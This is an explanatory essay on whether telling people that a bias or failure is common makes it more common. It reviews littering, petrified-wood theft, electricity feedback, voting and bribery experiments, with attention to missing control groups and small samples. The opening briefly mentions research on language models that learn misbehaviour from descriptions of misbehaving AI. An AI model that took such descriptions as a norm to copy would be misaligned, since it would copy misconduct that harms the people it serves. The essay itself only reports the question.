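# Does telling people that a bias or failure is common make it more common?

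## The question and the terms it needs

People who campaign against a social problem often begin by saying how widespread it is. American officials in the 1990s announced that more than 3 million young people smoked, and people who wanted a crackdown on tax cheating called it rampant and put the losses at $70 billion a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues gathered examples like these in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006) and warned that such messages could do harm because they also tell people that the behavior is common. Researchers have tested that concern in studies of littering, theft, voting, bribery and prejudice. Since 2025, a few have asked a related question about language models that learn from descriptions of misbehaving AI.

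One such claim is that "the vast majority of people have stereotypical preconceptions." Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt gave it to some of their participants before asking them to rate a group, such as women, on a list of stereotypical traits, according to Jarrett (2015), in *Why the message – that we're all prone to stereotyping others – is so dangerous*. Participants might rate more carefully because they realise that they too carry stereotypes, or more freely because they conclude that stereotyping is what people do. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt (2015), in *Condoning stereotyping*, compared these two predictions, and their results favoured the second.

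Trainers had a decent reason for choosing this message. Jarrett explains that people tend to become defensive when told that they personally are racist or ageist, so it seems kinder and more useful to say that nearly everyone has the fault and that everyone should resist it.

Other campaigners publish reassuringly low figures instead. Most students overestimate how much their peers drink, and a college can try to correct them. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports that nearly half of 746 American colleges surveyed in 2002 had tried this in some form against binge drinking. The results were mixed, and some campaigns seem to have increased drinking. So whether a figure does harm or good can't depend only on whether it is high or low.

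### What the terms mean

A prevalence message is a statement that a bias or failure is common or rare in some group. "Almost everyone stereotypes" is a high-prevalence message, and "very few people stereotype" is a low-prevalence one.

A descriptive norm is a person's belief about what others in a group commonly do, think or feel. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) called this the "is" meaning of a norm in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. The words "think or feel" come from the fuller definition in *Science Communication and the Problematic Impact of Descriptive Norms* (Peters, 2023). They matter because much stereotyping never becomes observable behavior.

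A message that a behaviour is common can fail to change the norm a hearer follows. The hearer may distrust the speaker, already believe the figure, or not care about the group it describes. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) reports that in research on sanitation in India, people were influenced by family and close friends but not by neighbours. A true and well-publicised figure about the neighbours would have changed very little there.

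A moral norm, in the "ought" sense of "norm", is what people believe others approve of or think is right. Psychologists usually call it an injunctive or prescriptive norm. Bicchieri and Dimant use "moral norm" more narrowly, for a rule that a person follows out of conviction whatever others do or think. Their example is refusing to hurt an innocent person. The broader meaning is the useful one for prevalence messages, because a campaigner can tell an audience what other people approve of but can hardly make them hold a conviction.

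Bicchieri (2023) notes in *Norm nudging* that when a speaker stresses how common a behaviour is, people usually infer that others also approve of it.

Expression is the part of a bias or failure that a researcher can measure in ratings, choices or acts, as distinct from the private attitude behind it. Schmader, Dennehy and Baron (2022) base their account in *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* on this distinction. In their account, a stereotype can come to mind automatically, but the person may still keep it out of what she says and does. If ratings become more stereotypical after a message, people may just have stopped holding back, without any change in their attitudes. The difference hardly matters to the job candidate being rated, but it affects the remedy, because someone who was holding back before the message can presumably do so again.

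Personal feedback means telling people about their own measured bias rather than how common the bias is. Interventions often combine the two. The cards that Schultz and colleagues hung on Californian front doors gave each household both its own electricity use and the neighbourhood average, so we can't attribute any effect to either one alone.

### Four routes from message to behaviour

Conformity is the route researchers have studied most. Cialdini and colleagues describe the hearer's reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Copying the majority saves effort and usually works well enough, and people do it even in matters as trivial as looking up at the sky. They can also copy others because they want to fit in. Jarrett reports an example from Duguid and Thomas-Hunt in which a business leader hears how few women run companies and, instead of acting, assumes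 that his peers must have had good reasons to leave the matter alone.

Through conformity, a hearer's behaviour moves towards the level of bias she takes the message to report. She shows the bias more if she had thought it rarer than that, and less if she had thought it more common. Peters concedes that descriptive norms have had no effect in some settings. Bicchieri and Dimant think this is because information about others can change only behaviour that already depends on what others do. For example, people put up umbrellas to stay dry, so a statistic about umbrella use won't change whether they do.

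Peters suggests that people who learn that a fault is widespread may also feel excused when they show it themselves. Bicchieri and Dimant make a similar point about harmful behaviour generally, and say that anti-corruption campaigns often end up making corruption look natural and permissible. The University of Virginia's business school, where Thomas-Hunt taught, published an article on her work titled *Everybody's Biased, So I Can Be Too*.

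An excuse increases the biased behaviour. Unlike conformity, it doesn't require the hearer to want to resemble anybody. He was already inclined to make the lazy judgement but felt some guilt that held him back, and the statistic reduces that guilt. An excuse should therefore work even on someone who had thought the fault *more* common than the speaker says, whereas conformity would make that person less biased. Most experiments can't separate the two, because both would increase bias in a hearer who had thought it rare.

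Campaigners hope for correction, in which the hearer recognises the fault in herself and tries to counter it, so that she does it less. Schmader and colleagues say this takes the motivation to be unbiased, awareness that control is needed, and the ability to exercise it. A prevalence message supplies at most some of the awareness. They also describe a field study at a large professional services firm in which employees watched an hour-long video, either on bias and strategies for controlling it or, in the comparison group, on open communication. Those who learned about bias became more supportive of women and more willing to back inclusion efforts. But when they later had the chance to mentor a new colleague or nominate someone for recognition, they did no more for women than the comparison group did. If an hour of instruction doesn't change behaviour, a single sentence about prevalence probably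 won't achieve much by correction alone.

Finally, hearers may expect someone to be watching. A speaker who brings up bias has shown an interest in it, and people sometimes suppress a stereotype for fear of the consequences, a motive that Schmader and colleagues distinguish from a sincere wish to be fair. This should reduce the behaviour, at least while people believe they are being watched. In a laboratory, it may do so because a participant who has just read about stereotyping and must now rate women on warmth can guess what the experimenter is looking for and adjust her answers.

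Expecting to be watched does not reliably restrain people, though. In *When a Nudge Backfires*, Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt ran laboratory and online studies of when observability, commonly thought to discourage antisocial behaviour, has the opposite effect. A message that misbehaviour is common can also reduce the fear of punishment because, as Bicchieri and Dimant point out, punishment can come to look ineffective or irrelevant when people expect many others to misbehave.

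### The comparison problem

All four routes may operate in the same person at once. A researcher sees only their net effect and can easily get even its direction wrong.

Comparing a high-prevalence message with a low-prevalence one can't show whether the first made a bias more common unless we also know how often people show the bias when they hear neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people show the bias in 60% of their choices after a high-prevalence message and in 50% after a low-prevalence message. If people who hear neither show it in 50%, the high-prevalence message raised the bias by ten percentage points. If they show it in 60%, the high-prevalence message had no effect and the low-prevalence message lowered the bias. If they show it in 65%, both messages lowered the bias, but the high-prevalence message lowered it less.

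To show that calling a behavior common makes it more common, an experiment needs a no-message control, a comparison group that is told nothing about prevalence. Several well-known experiments lack one. When Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested signs against the theft of petrified wood in an Arizona park, they rotated four signs and had no condition without a sign. Their results can show how the signs compare with one another, but not whether any of them raised theft above its usual level. In their abstract, Duguid and Thomas-Hunt report only comparisons between high- and low-prevalence messages for their first three experiments, and mention a no-message group only for the next two, Studies 2 and 3.

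Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour is a weaker substitute for a control group. Schultz and colleagues read electricity meters before and after the cards went up, and every household got a card. But a home with unusually low use in one fortnight tends to use more in the next even without a card, and changes in the weather also affect use. A group of homes without cards would have shown how much of the change was due to these other causes.

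### A numerical illustration

A small piece of arithmetic shows how one message can have opposite effects on two audiences. It is an illustration and not a finding, and nobody has estimated these numbers. Let behaviour be the percentage of a person's choices that show the bias, and let a message change it as follows:

change = *a* × (new belief about prevalence − old belief) − *c*

Here *a* is the weight the hearer gives to other people's behaviour, and *c* is the correction from noticing the fault in oneself. In this example, *c* is 4 points and *a* is 0.2, so a ten-point shift in belief moves behaviour by two points.

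Suppose two people have the same *a* and *c* but different beliefs about how common the bias is. Both are told that the vast majority have it, and both take this to mean 80%. The first had guessed 50%, so her belief rises by 30 points. Conformity adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points of bias and correction removes 4, leaving her 2 points worse. The second had guessed 90%, so his belief falls by 10 points. Conformity removes 2 points of bias and correction removes another 4, leaving him 6 points better.

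A moral norm might change the outcome. Suppose the speaker adds that most people think the bias is wrong, and that this halves the weight on what others do, to 0.1. The first hearer's result is then 3 − 4 = −1, so the message that had backfired now helps a little. The halving is an assumption, and Bicchieri cites contrary evidence that when people hear both that a bad behaviour is common and that others disapprove of it, they are influenced more by how common it is.

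The table adds a low-prevalence message, after which people believe the bias has a prevalence of 20%. Any mention of the bias is assumed to prompt the same 4-point correction.

| Old belief | Message | New belief | *a* | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | high prevalence | 80% | 0.2 | +2 |
| 90% | high prevalence | 80% | 0.2 | −6 |
| 50% | low prevalence | 20% | 0.2 | −10 |
| 90% | low prevalence | 20% | 0.2 | −18 |
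| 50% | high prevalence with moral norm | 80% | 0.1 | −1 |
| 90% | high prevalence with moral norm | 80% | 0.1 | −5 |

The first four rows show the comparison problem. The gap between the high-prevalence and low-prevalence groups is 12 points both among people who had guessed 50% and among people who had guessed 90%. An experimenter without a no-message control would get the same result from both audiences, although the high-prevalence message raised the bias in one and lowered it in the other.

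Real audiences include people with different prior guesses. Schultz and colleagues cite estimates ranging from a fifth to nearly a half for the share of students who *underestimate* their peers' drinking. In this sketch, the average effect of the high-prevalence message is zero when three-quarters of the hearers had guessed 50% and the rest 90%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the message did nothing. Effects can also vary because hearers interpret the wording differently. Bicchieri observes that one hearer may take "the majority" to mean 51% and another 90%. If our first hearer had taken "vast majority" to mean 60%, her bias would have dropped by 2 points instead of rising by 2.

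The formula leaves out a good deal. An excuse would add a positive amount for some hearers, and fear of being watched would increase *c*. For behaviour that doesn't depend on others, *a* is zero and only the correction remains. Still, Schultz and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Californian homes. After residents learned the neighbourhood average, heavy users cut their consumption and light users increased it. When the researchers also drew a smiling face on light users' cards to show approval, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The parallel is loose because the researchers sorted homes by electricity use and never asked residents what they had believed about their neighbours.

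## Litter, stolen wood and household electricity, 1990 to 2007

The study of Californian homes came late in a line of field research that began with litter. Around 1990, psychologists disagreed about whether social norms explained much of what people do, and critics complained that the concept was vague, often contradictory and hard to test. Cialdini and colleagues replied that people know many norms at once and follow the one they are thinking about at the time, an idea they called the focus theory of normative conduct. A driver in a filthy car park may know that people disapprove of littering and also see that many of them litter. According to the theory, whether she litters depends on which of these facts she is thinking about.

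If that is right, a prevalence message can change behaviour without changing anybody's beliefs, just by making hearers think about something they already knew. On a pure conformity account, a message that confirms an old belief should have no effect.

### Handbills in a car park

To test the theory, the researchers varied what people had done in a place and, separately, whether a newcomer noticed it. They observed 139 visitors walking back to their cars in a university hospital's car park. For some visitors they covered the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups, and for the others they kept it clean. As each visitor came out of the lift, someone working for the researchers walked towards them. Half the time this person dropped a large handbill so that the visitor would glance at the floor, and otherwise just walked past. Visitors then found a similar handbill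 under their windscreen wipers, with no bin in sight, and a hidden observer noted whether they threw it on the ground.

In the littered car park, 32% of visitors dropped the handbill when the stranger had just walked past, and 54% did when the stranger had littered. In the clean car park, the figures were 14% and 6%. So seeing someone litter went with more littering on a dirty floor and less on a clean one. The researchers' explanation for the decrease in the clean car park is that a single handbill on a clean floor makes people notice how clean it is. Imitation can't explain the decrease, and neither can the thought that one more piece of paper will do little harm, because that should tempt people more once there is already litter on the floor.

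The overall difference between dirty and clean floors, 41% against 11%, was well beyond chance, and so was the interaction between the two factors. But neither the rise from 32% to 54% nor the fall from 14% to 6% was statistically significant by itself. The team tested for the fall twice more. On an amusement park path, 18% of people littered when the path was clean and 10% when it had one handbill on it, but this difference was not significant either. Then they tested 484 residents of a women's dormitory, using a hollowed-out watermelon rind as the one conspicuous piece of litter. With the rind there, littering fell significantly, from 10.7% to 3.6%.

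The finding about single pieces of litter has not held up well. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work of Cialdini and colleagues, by Bergquist and colleagues in 2021, and records the outcome as mixed. People again littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but the results for a single piece of litter contradicted the original. The single-piece result was what distinguished focus theory from its rivals. Without it, the thought that everybody litters is only one of several reasons why people may litter more in dirty places.

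On a windy day during the first experiment, the litter blew up against a wall as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody added to it. This gave the researchers the idea of sweeping the litter into piles to hint that someone disapproved of littering. After a stranger dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors to the car park littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles, though there was plenty of litter in both cases.

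### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Litter on a floor is only evidence of what people do, but Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona told visitors directly, on prominent signs, that people stole 14 tons of petrified wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". Cialdini and colleagues suspected that such signs encouraged theft, and the park let them test their own.

Over five weekends, the researchers put signs about three feet square at the start of three paths and laid 20 pieces of wood along each path. Every two hours, they counted the missing pieces and changed the sign. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile", pieces that remorseful visitors had posted back. The study included 2,655 visitors. Two of the signs described what past visitors had done, with pictures of three people doing it, and two made a request. The researchers published only the percentages taken, but the number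 of pieces can be calculated from them.

| Main wording of the sign | Pieces laid out | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |

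The top two rows show whether calling theft common leads to more of it than calling theft rare. Their theft rates are 7.92% and 5.00%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Retellings usually compare the top row with the bottom one, where the rate differs almost fivefold, but those signs differ in more than prevalence, since one describes what people do and the other asks them not to do it. The prevalence sign did significantly worse than the other three signs combined, which averaged 4.00%, but that average includes the very successful "please don't" sign.

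The experiment's results are based on just 55 missing pieces of wood. The statistical tests treat each piece as a separate event, although one family may well have taken several. If one family took five of the 19 pieces in the top row, the rate without them would be 5.8%, close to the rates for the two middling signs. The number of pieces taken also depends on how many people walk past. Rotating the signs evens this out only roughly, because each sign got just 15 sessions on a single path, or 12 for the prevalence sign because of a rainstorm. A study of this size at one site can show that "please don't" probably works better than "many past visitors have", but it can't give a trustworthy estimate of how much harm a prevalence message does.

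The 2006 article does not report a condition without a sign, but other accounts of the experiment do. Isegoria's blog post *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* quotes the popular book *Yes!*, which gives a theft rate of 2.92% without a sign. A Macmillan textbook also says that visitors took more wood with the sign than without one, and cites a 2003 publication by Cialdini.

The 2.92% figure may well be genuine. Five sessions on each of five weekends, with 60 pieces put out each time, would have needed 1,500 pieces, but the four signs were due to use only 1,200. A no-sign condition would account for the rest, and seven pieces out of 240 rounds to 2.92%. A separate field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a similar theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition, though it may have counted theft differently.

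Even if we accept the 2.92%, theft was also higher under "please leave petrified wood in the park" than under no sign at all, and higher under the sign that praised the vast majority. The theory doesn't predict that a polite request would nearly double theft. Perhaps almost any sign on the subject gives people the idea of taking a piece. Or perhaps numbers this small vary by chance, in which case the rise under the prevalence sign is suspect too. Even visitors who saw no sign had probably already read about the 14 tons, so they were not a comparison group that had received no message.

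A similar experiment on hikers did include a control. Winter (2006), in *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking*, tested four sign messages in California's Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks. Hikers left the trail least often when the sign asked them not to, and most often when it described how others had strayed, though even then they strayed much less than with no sign. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, which summarises her work, the rates were 5% with "please don't", 18.7% with "many past visitors have gone off the established paths" and 30.9% with no sign.

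The signs therefore ranked in the same order in both parks, but the control ranked differently. One possible reason is that straying was common among hikers and theft was rare in the forest. A hiker who has watched other people cut across the grass learns little from a sign saying that many do, but the sign still reminds her that it does damage. A forest visitor who would never have thought of taking wood learns from the sign that many people have. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the theft result rests on so few pieces of wood that the difference between the parks may be due to chance.

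Park officials in Arizona kept their old signs after they saw the experiment's results. Visitors had told rangers in interviews that hearing about a large theft problem would make them less likely to steal. Cialdini and colleagues were disappointed that the officials gave more weight to these opinions than to the experiment. People are poor judges of what influences them, but given the experiment's numbers, the officials' caution wasn't absurd.

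The researchers also criticized the park on grounds that don't depend on the experiment. Fewer than 5% of visitors took wood when they had the chance, but with about a million visitors a year, the park still lost tons of it. The official sign was therefore accurate, but by giving the total loss instead of the share of visitors who stole, it let readers imagine that theft was normal. The park could have told them, just as accurately, that thieves were a tiny minority.

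### Electricity in San Marcos

Every home has an electricity meter, so Schultz and colleagues had a better measure than missing stones. The local utility refused to share its data, so the team read the meters themselves in San Marcos, California. They began with 290 households, three of which withdrew. They measured each household's use over two weeks, matched households on that baseline and divided them at random into two groups.

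Every household got a door card with the comparison and tips for saving power, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. For half the households, a researcher also drew a face on the card, a happy one if the household had used less than average and a sad one if it had used more. The table shows average daily use, in kilowatt-hours, before the first card and in the week after it.

| Household's use at the start | Card | Households | Before | After | Change |
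|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 64 | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 63 | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 79 | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 81 | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Light users who learned only that they were below average went on to use about 9% more, whereas the rise among those who also got a happy face was not significant. The team left a second card a week after the first and read the meters again three weeks later. By then the light users were 0.98 kilowatt-hours above their baseline without the face and 0.10 above it with the face. (These later figures leave out 41 households that had moved from one side of the average to the other.)

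The happy face, a sign of approval, probably helped limit the rise among light users, but the evidence is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. The researchers mainly tested each group against its own baseline, and one group's change can be significant and another's not without the two being reliably different. By a rough calculation from their published figures, the early gap between the two groups of light users, 0.65 kilowatt-hours, is about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. The later gap, 0.88 kilowatt-hours, is about twice its standard error, right at the usual threshold for significance. At least ordinary drift can't explain the gap, since households were randomly assigned to get the face or not and all had the same weather.

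The rise itself, however, could have happened without the comparison. Across all 143 households that got only the comparison, the fall among heavy users and the rise among light users almost cancel, leaving an average change of −0.05 kilowatt-hours a day. Conformity to the average could produce this, but so could regression to the mean, in which households drift back to their normal use even if the card has no effect.

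*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two experiments that repeated the design and added the control groups it had lacked. The researchers sorted students by how much fruit they ate in one study and by how many unhealthy snacks they ate in the other. A week later, half of the students in each category learned how they compared with others, and the rest heard nothing. The message didn't change what students ate relative to the control groups in either study. Two null results about eating don't prove that the San Marcos cards had no effect on electricity use, but they make drift toward the average a serious rival explanation for the best-known demonstration of a boomerang, in which good performers get worse after learning the norm.

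Reports that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' can reduce that use. Two entrepreneurs launched a company, Opower, based on the San Marcos findings, and in 2008 it began sending households printed reports on how their use compared with that of similar homes nearby. In their 2018 retrospective on the San Marcos study, Schultz and colleagues explain that Opower at first randomly assigned homes to receive the reports or nothing. Across more than 100 programmes, average savings ranged from 2% to 5%. In one large trial, homes kept about half of the saving after the reports stopped. Each report combined personal feedback, a comparison and a mark of approval, so these trials can't isolate the effect of the comparison.

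Costa and Kahn reanalysed Opower's data and found that electricity use rose rather than fell among politically conservative households that used more than the norm, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy. The report told these households that they used more than their neighbours, so conformity would have made them cut back. Schultz and colleagues think they associated saving energy with a group they wanted to distance themselves from.

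### What the pooled studies add

Famous experiments are a biased sample, because striking results attract attention. A meta-analysis gives a better idea of the usual effect because it pools every study that meets fixed criteria. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 randomised trials of social norms messages about health, with 85,759 participants. The topics range from diet and drinking to vaccination and doctors' prescribing. The researchers registered their plan in advance and included only trials in developed countries with participants aged 16 or over.

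The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.19. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary. At 0.14, a randomly chosen person who got a message would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if messages had no effect. The researchers estimate that true effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, the message makes people's behaviour slightly worse in roughly one setting in five.

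Even the small average may be due to publication bias. The less precise studies reported suspiciously many positive results, as one would expect if small studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. When Papakonstantinou and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for this bias, their estimate fell to 0.01, with a range from 0.00 to 0.09. They conclude that these messages don't improve health behaviour.

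That conclusion is a little too firm. The trials with the lowest risk of bias gave a larger average before the correction, 0.19, which the researchers say needs further investigation. They also report a Bayes factor that, by the usual convention, favours an effect over no effect. Either the label or the interpretation is probably wrong, so the estimate and its range are safer to rely on. An effect of 0.09 could still be useful if a message costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. But nothing in these results suggests that a sentence about what others do has much effect on the average person.

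This may be because the messages didn't change what people believed about others, which would have left them with nothing new to conform to. Few of the trials checked whether those beliefs had changed, and most used a single message or letter. The study that stood out, with an effect of 0.99, followed a statewide media campaign about alcohol that ran for 15 months.

The pooled trials can't show whether descriptive or moral norms are stronger, because 79 of the 89 used descriptive norms alone and only four used moral norms alone. Bläuer, Bremermann-Reiser and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting healthier food purchases via social media*, judge from earlier research that descriptive norms work better for healthy eating. They suspect that people resist being told what they ought to eat but use what others eat as a guide. They also cite studies that found the reverse or no difference, including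 the Petrified Forest experiment, where a "please don't" message worked best. Most health campaigns describe a majority whose behaviour the campaigners approve of, so they don't show what people do when the two kinds of norm conflict.

The health trials bear only indirectly on messages that a failure is common, because most of them advertise good behaviour. One typical text message told women in the London borough of Hillingdon that 7 out of 10 had gone for cervical screening in the past year. If people barely conform to such messages, they may not conform much to equally short messages about failures either. That possibility weakens warnings against publicising failures that, like Peters's, draw on the classic norm studies. But hearing that a failure is common may also give people an excuse. Someone tempted to pocket a stone may feel better about it after hearing that many visitors have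 done the same. Trials of screening letters could not detect this effect, because hearing that most women went gives no excuse to someone who would rather skip her screening.

Outside the parks, Cialdini and colleagues point to education programmes that publicised bad behaviour and went wrong. At one university, many young women described their own harmful eating to an audience of students, who afterwards showed more symptoms of eating disorders than before. In another programme, junior high-school pupils practised refusing classmates who kept urging them to drink, and came to believe that drinking was more common than they had thought. Both programmes did far more than state how common the behaviour was. The students who heard the testimonies, for example, may also have learned how people starve themselves.

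## Telling citizens that not voting or bribery is common, 2009 to 2022

Campaigners trying to raise turnout or reduce bribery have also tended to stress how common nonvoting and bribery are. Voting is a good test of whether this backfires, because news of low turnout gives people reasons both to vote and to stay home. Each vote is more likely to decide the result when fewer people vote, so someone who weighs the effect of their vote has more reason to go, while someone who wants to do what others do has less.

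Gerber and Rogers (2009), in *Descriptive Social Norms and Motivation to Vote*, tested two telephone scripts on registered voters in New Jersey and California, one emphasising high turnout in the state and the other low turnout. Voters who heard the high-turnout script were 3.5 percentage points more likely to say they were certain to vote. The wish to conform therefore seems to have slightly outweighed the reasoning that a vote counts more when fewer people vote.

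This result only compares the two scripts, so it can't show whether complaints about low turnout discourage anyone from voting. The Decision Lab's *How social norms increased voting intentions by 7%* gives a larger headline figure and adds that the choice of script mattered for occasional voters but made no significant difference to frequent ones. Frequent voters presumably vote out of habit or conviction and would have said "certain" whichever script they heard.

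Telling a caller that you are certain to vote takes no effort, and some people who say it don't vote. Keane and Nickerson (2017) cite evidence on actual turnout from Enos, who found that reporting the turnout of ethnically distinct neighbourhoods can raise it. But residents also learn from such a report that someone is tracking turnout, so the increase doesn't prove that they were copying their neighbours. In 2008, the campaign group Voto Latino tried a similar appeal on young Latinos in Colorado, using the figure that only 20% of Latino voters under 35 had voted in 2006. Keane and Nickerson warn that people may conclude from such a figure that "people like me don't vote." A survey of intentions can't show whether accountability or discouragement has more effect on turnout.

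### A flyer about rising corruption in Costa Rica

When people believe bribery is common, both conformity and a calculation of the risks push them toward offering bribes. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the calculation with a driver stopped by the police. If she offers a bribe to an honest officer, she risks a second penalty on top of her fine, so the offer seems safer the more officers she believes are corrupt.

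A simplified version of their argument makes the point exact. Let *p* be the share of officers who would accept, *F* the fine, *b* the bribe and *P* the extra penalty for offering one to an honest officer. Offering costs her *pb* + (1 − *p*)(*F* + *P*) on average, and not offering costs *F*. The offer therefore pays when

*p* > *P* / (*P* + *F* − *b*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine is $100, the bribe $40 and the extra penalty $140. Offering a bribe then costs less on average than paying the fine if more than 70% of officers are corrupt. A driver who had guessed 60% and learns that the figure is 80% now has a good reason to offer one, even if she has no desire to conform and feels no less guilty than before. In the researchers' own model, officers reason about drivers in the same way. A society can then settle into a stable state where every stop ends in a bribe or one where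 none does, depending partly on what people expect.

To test this, interviewers questioned 4,200 adults in and around San José between October 2013 and April 2014. A third saw a flyer headed "Did you know that corruption in Costa Rica has increased?" Its bar chart showed that the share of Costa Ricans who had personally witnessed a corrupt act rose from 16% in 2006 to 24% in 2011. Another third saw a flyer about a different failure of the state. It reported that the courts had received 6,812 cases of assault with a deadly weapon in one year, and that only 47 people had gone to jail for it. The rest saw no flyer and served as a no-message control group, which the published Petrified Forest results lacked.

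Later in the interview came the question of whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket. Because people may lie about this, the researchers first asked it in a disguised form. Respondents read two statements, one that their mother was born in October, November or December, and one that they would pay the bribe. They answered "A" if both statements were true or neither was, and "B" if exactly one was true. Neither answer gives an individual away. But the researchers knew that 26.4% of mothers were born in those months, so they could work out the share of a whole group willing to bribe:

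share willing = (0.736 − share answering A) / 0.472

For example, if 60.9% of a group answer "A", about 27% of them would bribe. The protection makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.472 roughly doubles the sampling error. To recover some precision, interviewers asked the question again openly at the end, and the researchers combined the two answers.

By this combined measure, 35% of those who saw the corruption flyer would bribe the officer, compared with 27% of those who saw no flyer. The difference of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15, and is the article's largest estimate for everyone who was shown the flyer, whether or not they took it in. The difference was 6 points in the disguised answers alone and 3 points in the open answers alone, and neither was statistically significant. When the researchers assumed that the flyers hadn't affected how honestly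 people answered the open question, they estimated a difference of 5 points. All the estimates are positive, so the flyer probably made people more willing to bribe, but perhaps by only half of the 8 points.

The flyer may have made people readier to admit what they would have done anyway, but that isn't enough to explain the result. If it were, the open answers should have risen most, since the disguised ones didn't require anyone to admit anything. Instead, the open answers rose least. General bad news about the state isn't enough to explain the result either, because the flyer about assaults had no significant effect.

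Corbacho and colleagues doubt that the same flyer would work everywhere. Costa Rica had a fairly clean reputation until a run of scandals that included the indictment of three former presidents, and the researchers think beliefs there were unusually open to change. In a country with a long-settled reputation, it would be hard to change people's expectations with a flyer.

### Five messages in Lagos

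Nigeria has a settled reputation for corruption, and two-thirds of its people believe the problem is widespread. Governments and donors pay for awareness campaigns in such countries, encouraged by a United Nations convention that asks states to publicise the "existence, causes and gravity" of corruption. In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) tested the effects of this kind of publicity in Lagos.

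Interviewers visited a representative sample of households in December 2019 and January 2020. They gave each participant one of five messages, each a paragraph long, or no message. After some survey questions, 1,200 people, about 200 from each group, played a game for real money on a tablet that hid their choice from the interviewer. Each player learned that she and a stranger elsewhere in the city had $5 apiece, and that she could pay a third party a bribe of $1.50 to get the stranger's money as well. If she bribed, she left with $8.50, about four days' pay at the minimum wage, and the stranger got nothing. (The stranger didn't exist, as the interviewers explained afterwards.)

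Among players who received no message, 41% paid the bribe. Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues reran the analysis in *Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging* (2023) and got the same results, shown here as changes from that 41%.

| Subject of the message | Change in bribery, percentage points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| How widespread corruption is in Nigeria | +13 | 0.013 |
| Condemnation of corruption by religious leaders | +10 | 0.046 |
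| The Lagos State government's success against corruption | +8 | 0.114 |
| Corruption as a local problem for communities to fight | +3 | 0.493 |
| Corruption as theft of the taxes people pay | −2 | 0.773 |

The message about the extent of corruption did worst, as critics of such messages would expect. But messages condemning corruption or reporting success against it didn't reduce bribery either. With 200 players in each group, the difference between any two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to rank the top three messages reliably.

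The estimated effects may also be too large. A study with groups this small has a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it is around 14 points. When a smaller true effect reaches significance, the study usually overestimates it. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues add that they found no preregistered analysis plan, and that the result for the religious message is no longer significant under some equally reasonable methods.

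If we trust at least the direction of the 13-point effect, we can rule out two explanations. The driver's calculation doesn't apply, because the bribe in the Lagos game always worked, nobody could punish it, and it paid $3.50 more than not bribing, whatever players believed about other Nigerians. Players also weren't conforming to a new, higher estimate of corruption, because Cheeseman and Peiffer found that the messages hadn't changed people's beliefs about how common it is. The message may have made players think about something they already knew, in line with the focus theory from the littering experiments, or it may have given them an excuse. Cheeseman and Peiffer favour a kind of fatigue, in which people who already feel overwhelmed by corruption resign themselves to it.

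### What hearers already believed

To find out which people the messages made more likely to bribe, Cheeseman and Peiffer divided the sample by how common people thought corruption was. Among the 57% they call "pessimistic perceivers", the message about widespread corruption and the one about religious condemnation each raised bribery by about 20 points. The messages about government success and about taxes each raised it by about 12 points. Among everyone else, no message raised bribery, and the one about taxes lowered it by 15 points.

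This is the opposite of what would happen if people conformed to a stated figure, since those who already think nearly everyone is corrupt learn the least from hearing it again. It would fit well with resignation. It would also be a problem for campaigners, because in a country like Nigeria most people who see any billboard are pessimists.

The reanalysis gives good reasons to doubt the split, however. Nearly 90% of the sample called corruption among officials common or very common, so the split separated people who mostly agreed with each other. Someone who thought corruption was very common among officials and very widespread in Nigeria, and who agreed that most people she knew had paid a bribe, could still count as a non-pessimist. When Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues moved the cutoff, the results for pessimists became unreliable. They also tested whether the two groups reacted differently,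 a test missing from the original article, and found clear evidence of a difference only for the message about taxes. And the interviewers had asked about these beliefs after giving the messages, which can bias such a comparison even if the messages didn't change the average belief.

Corbacho and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Costa Rica and found no significant difference between people with different prior beliefs. It is therefore still unclear whether pessimists react worse, and finding out would take a much larger study.

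### Is mentioning bribery enough?

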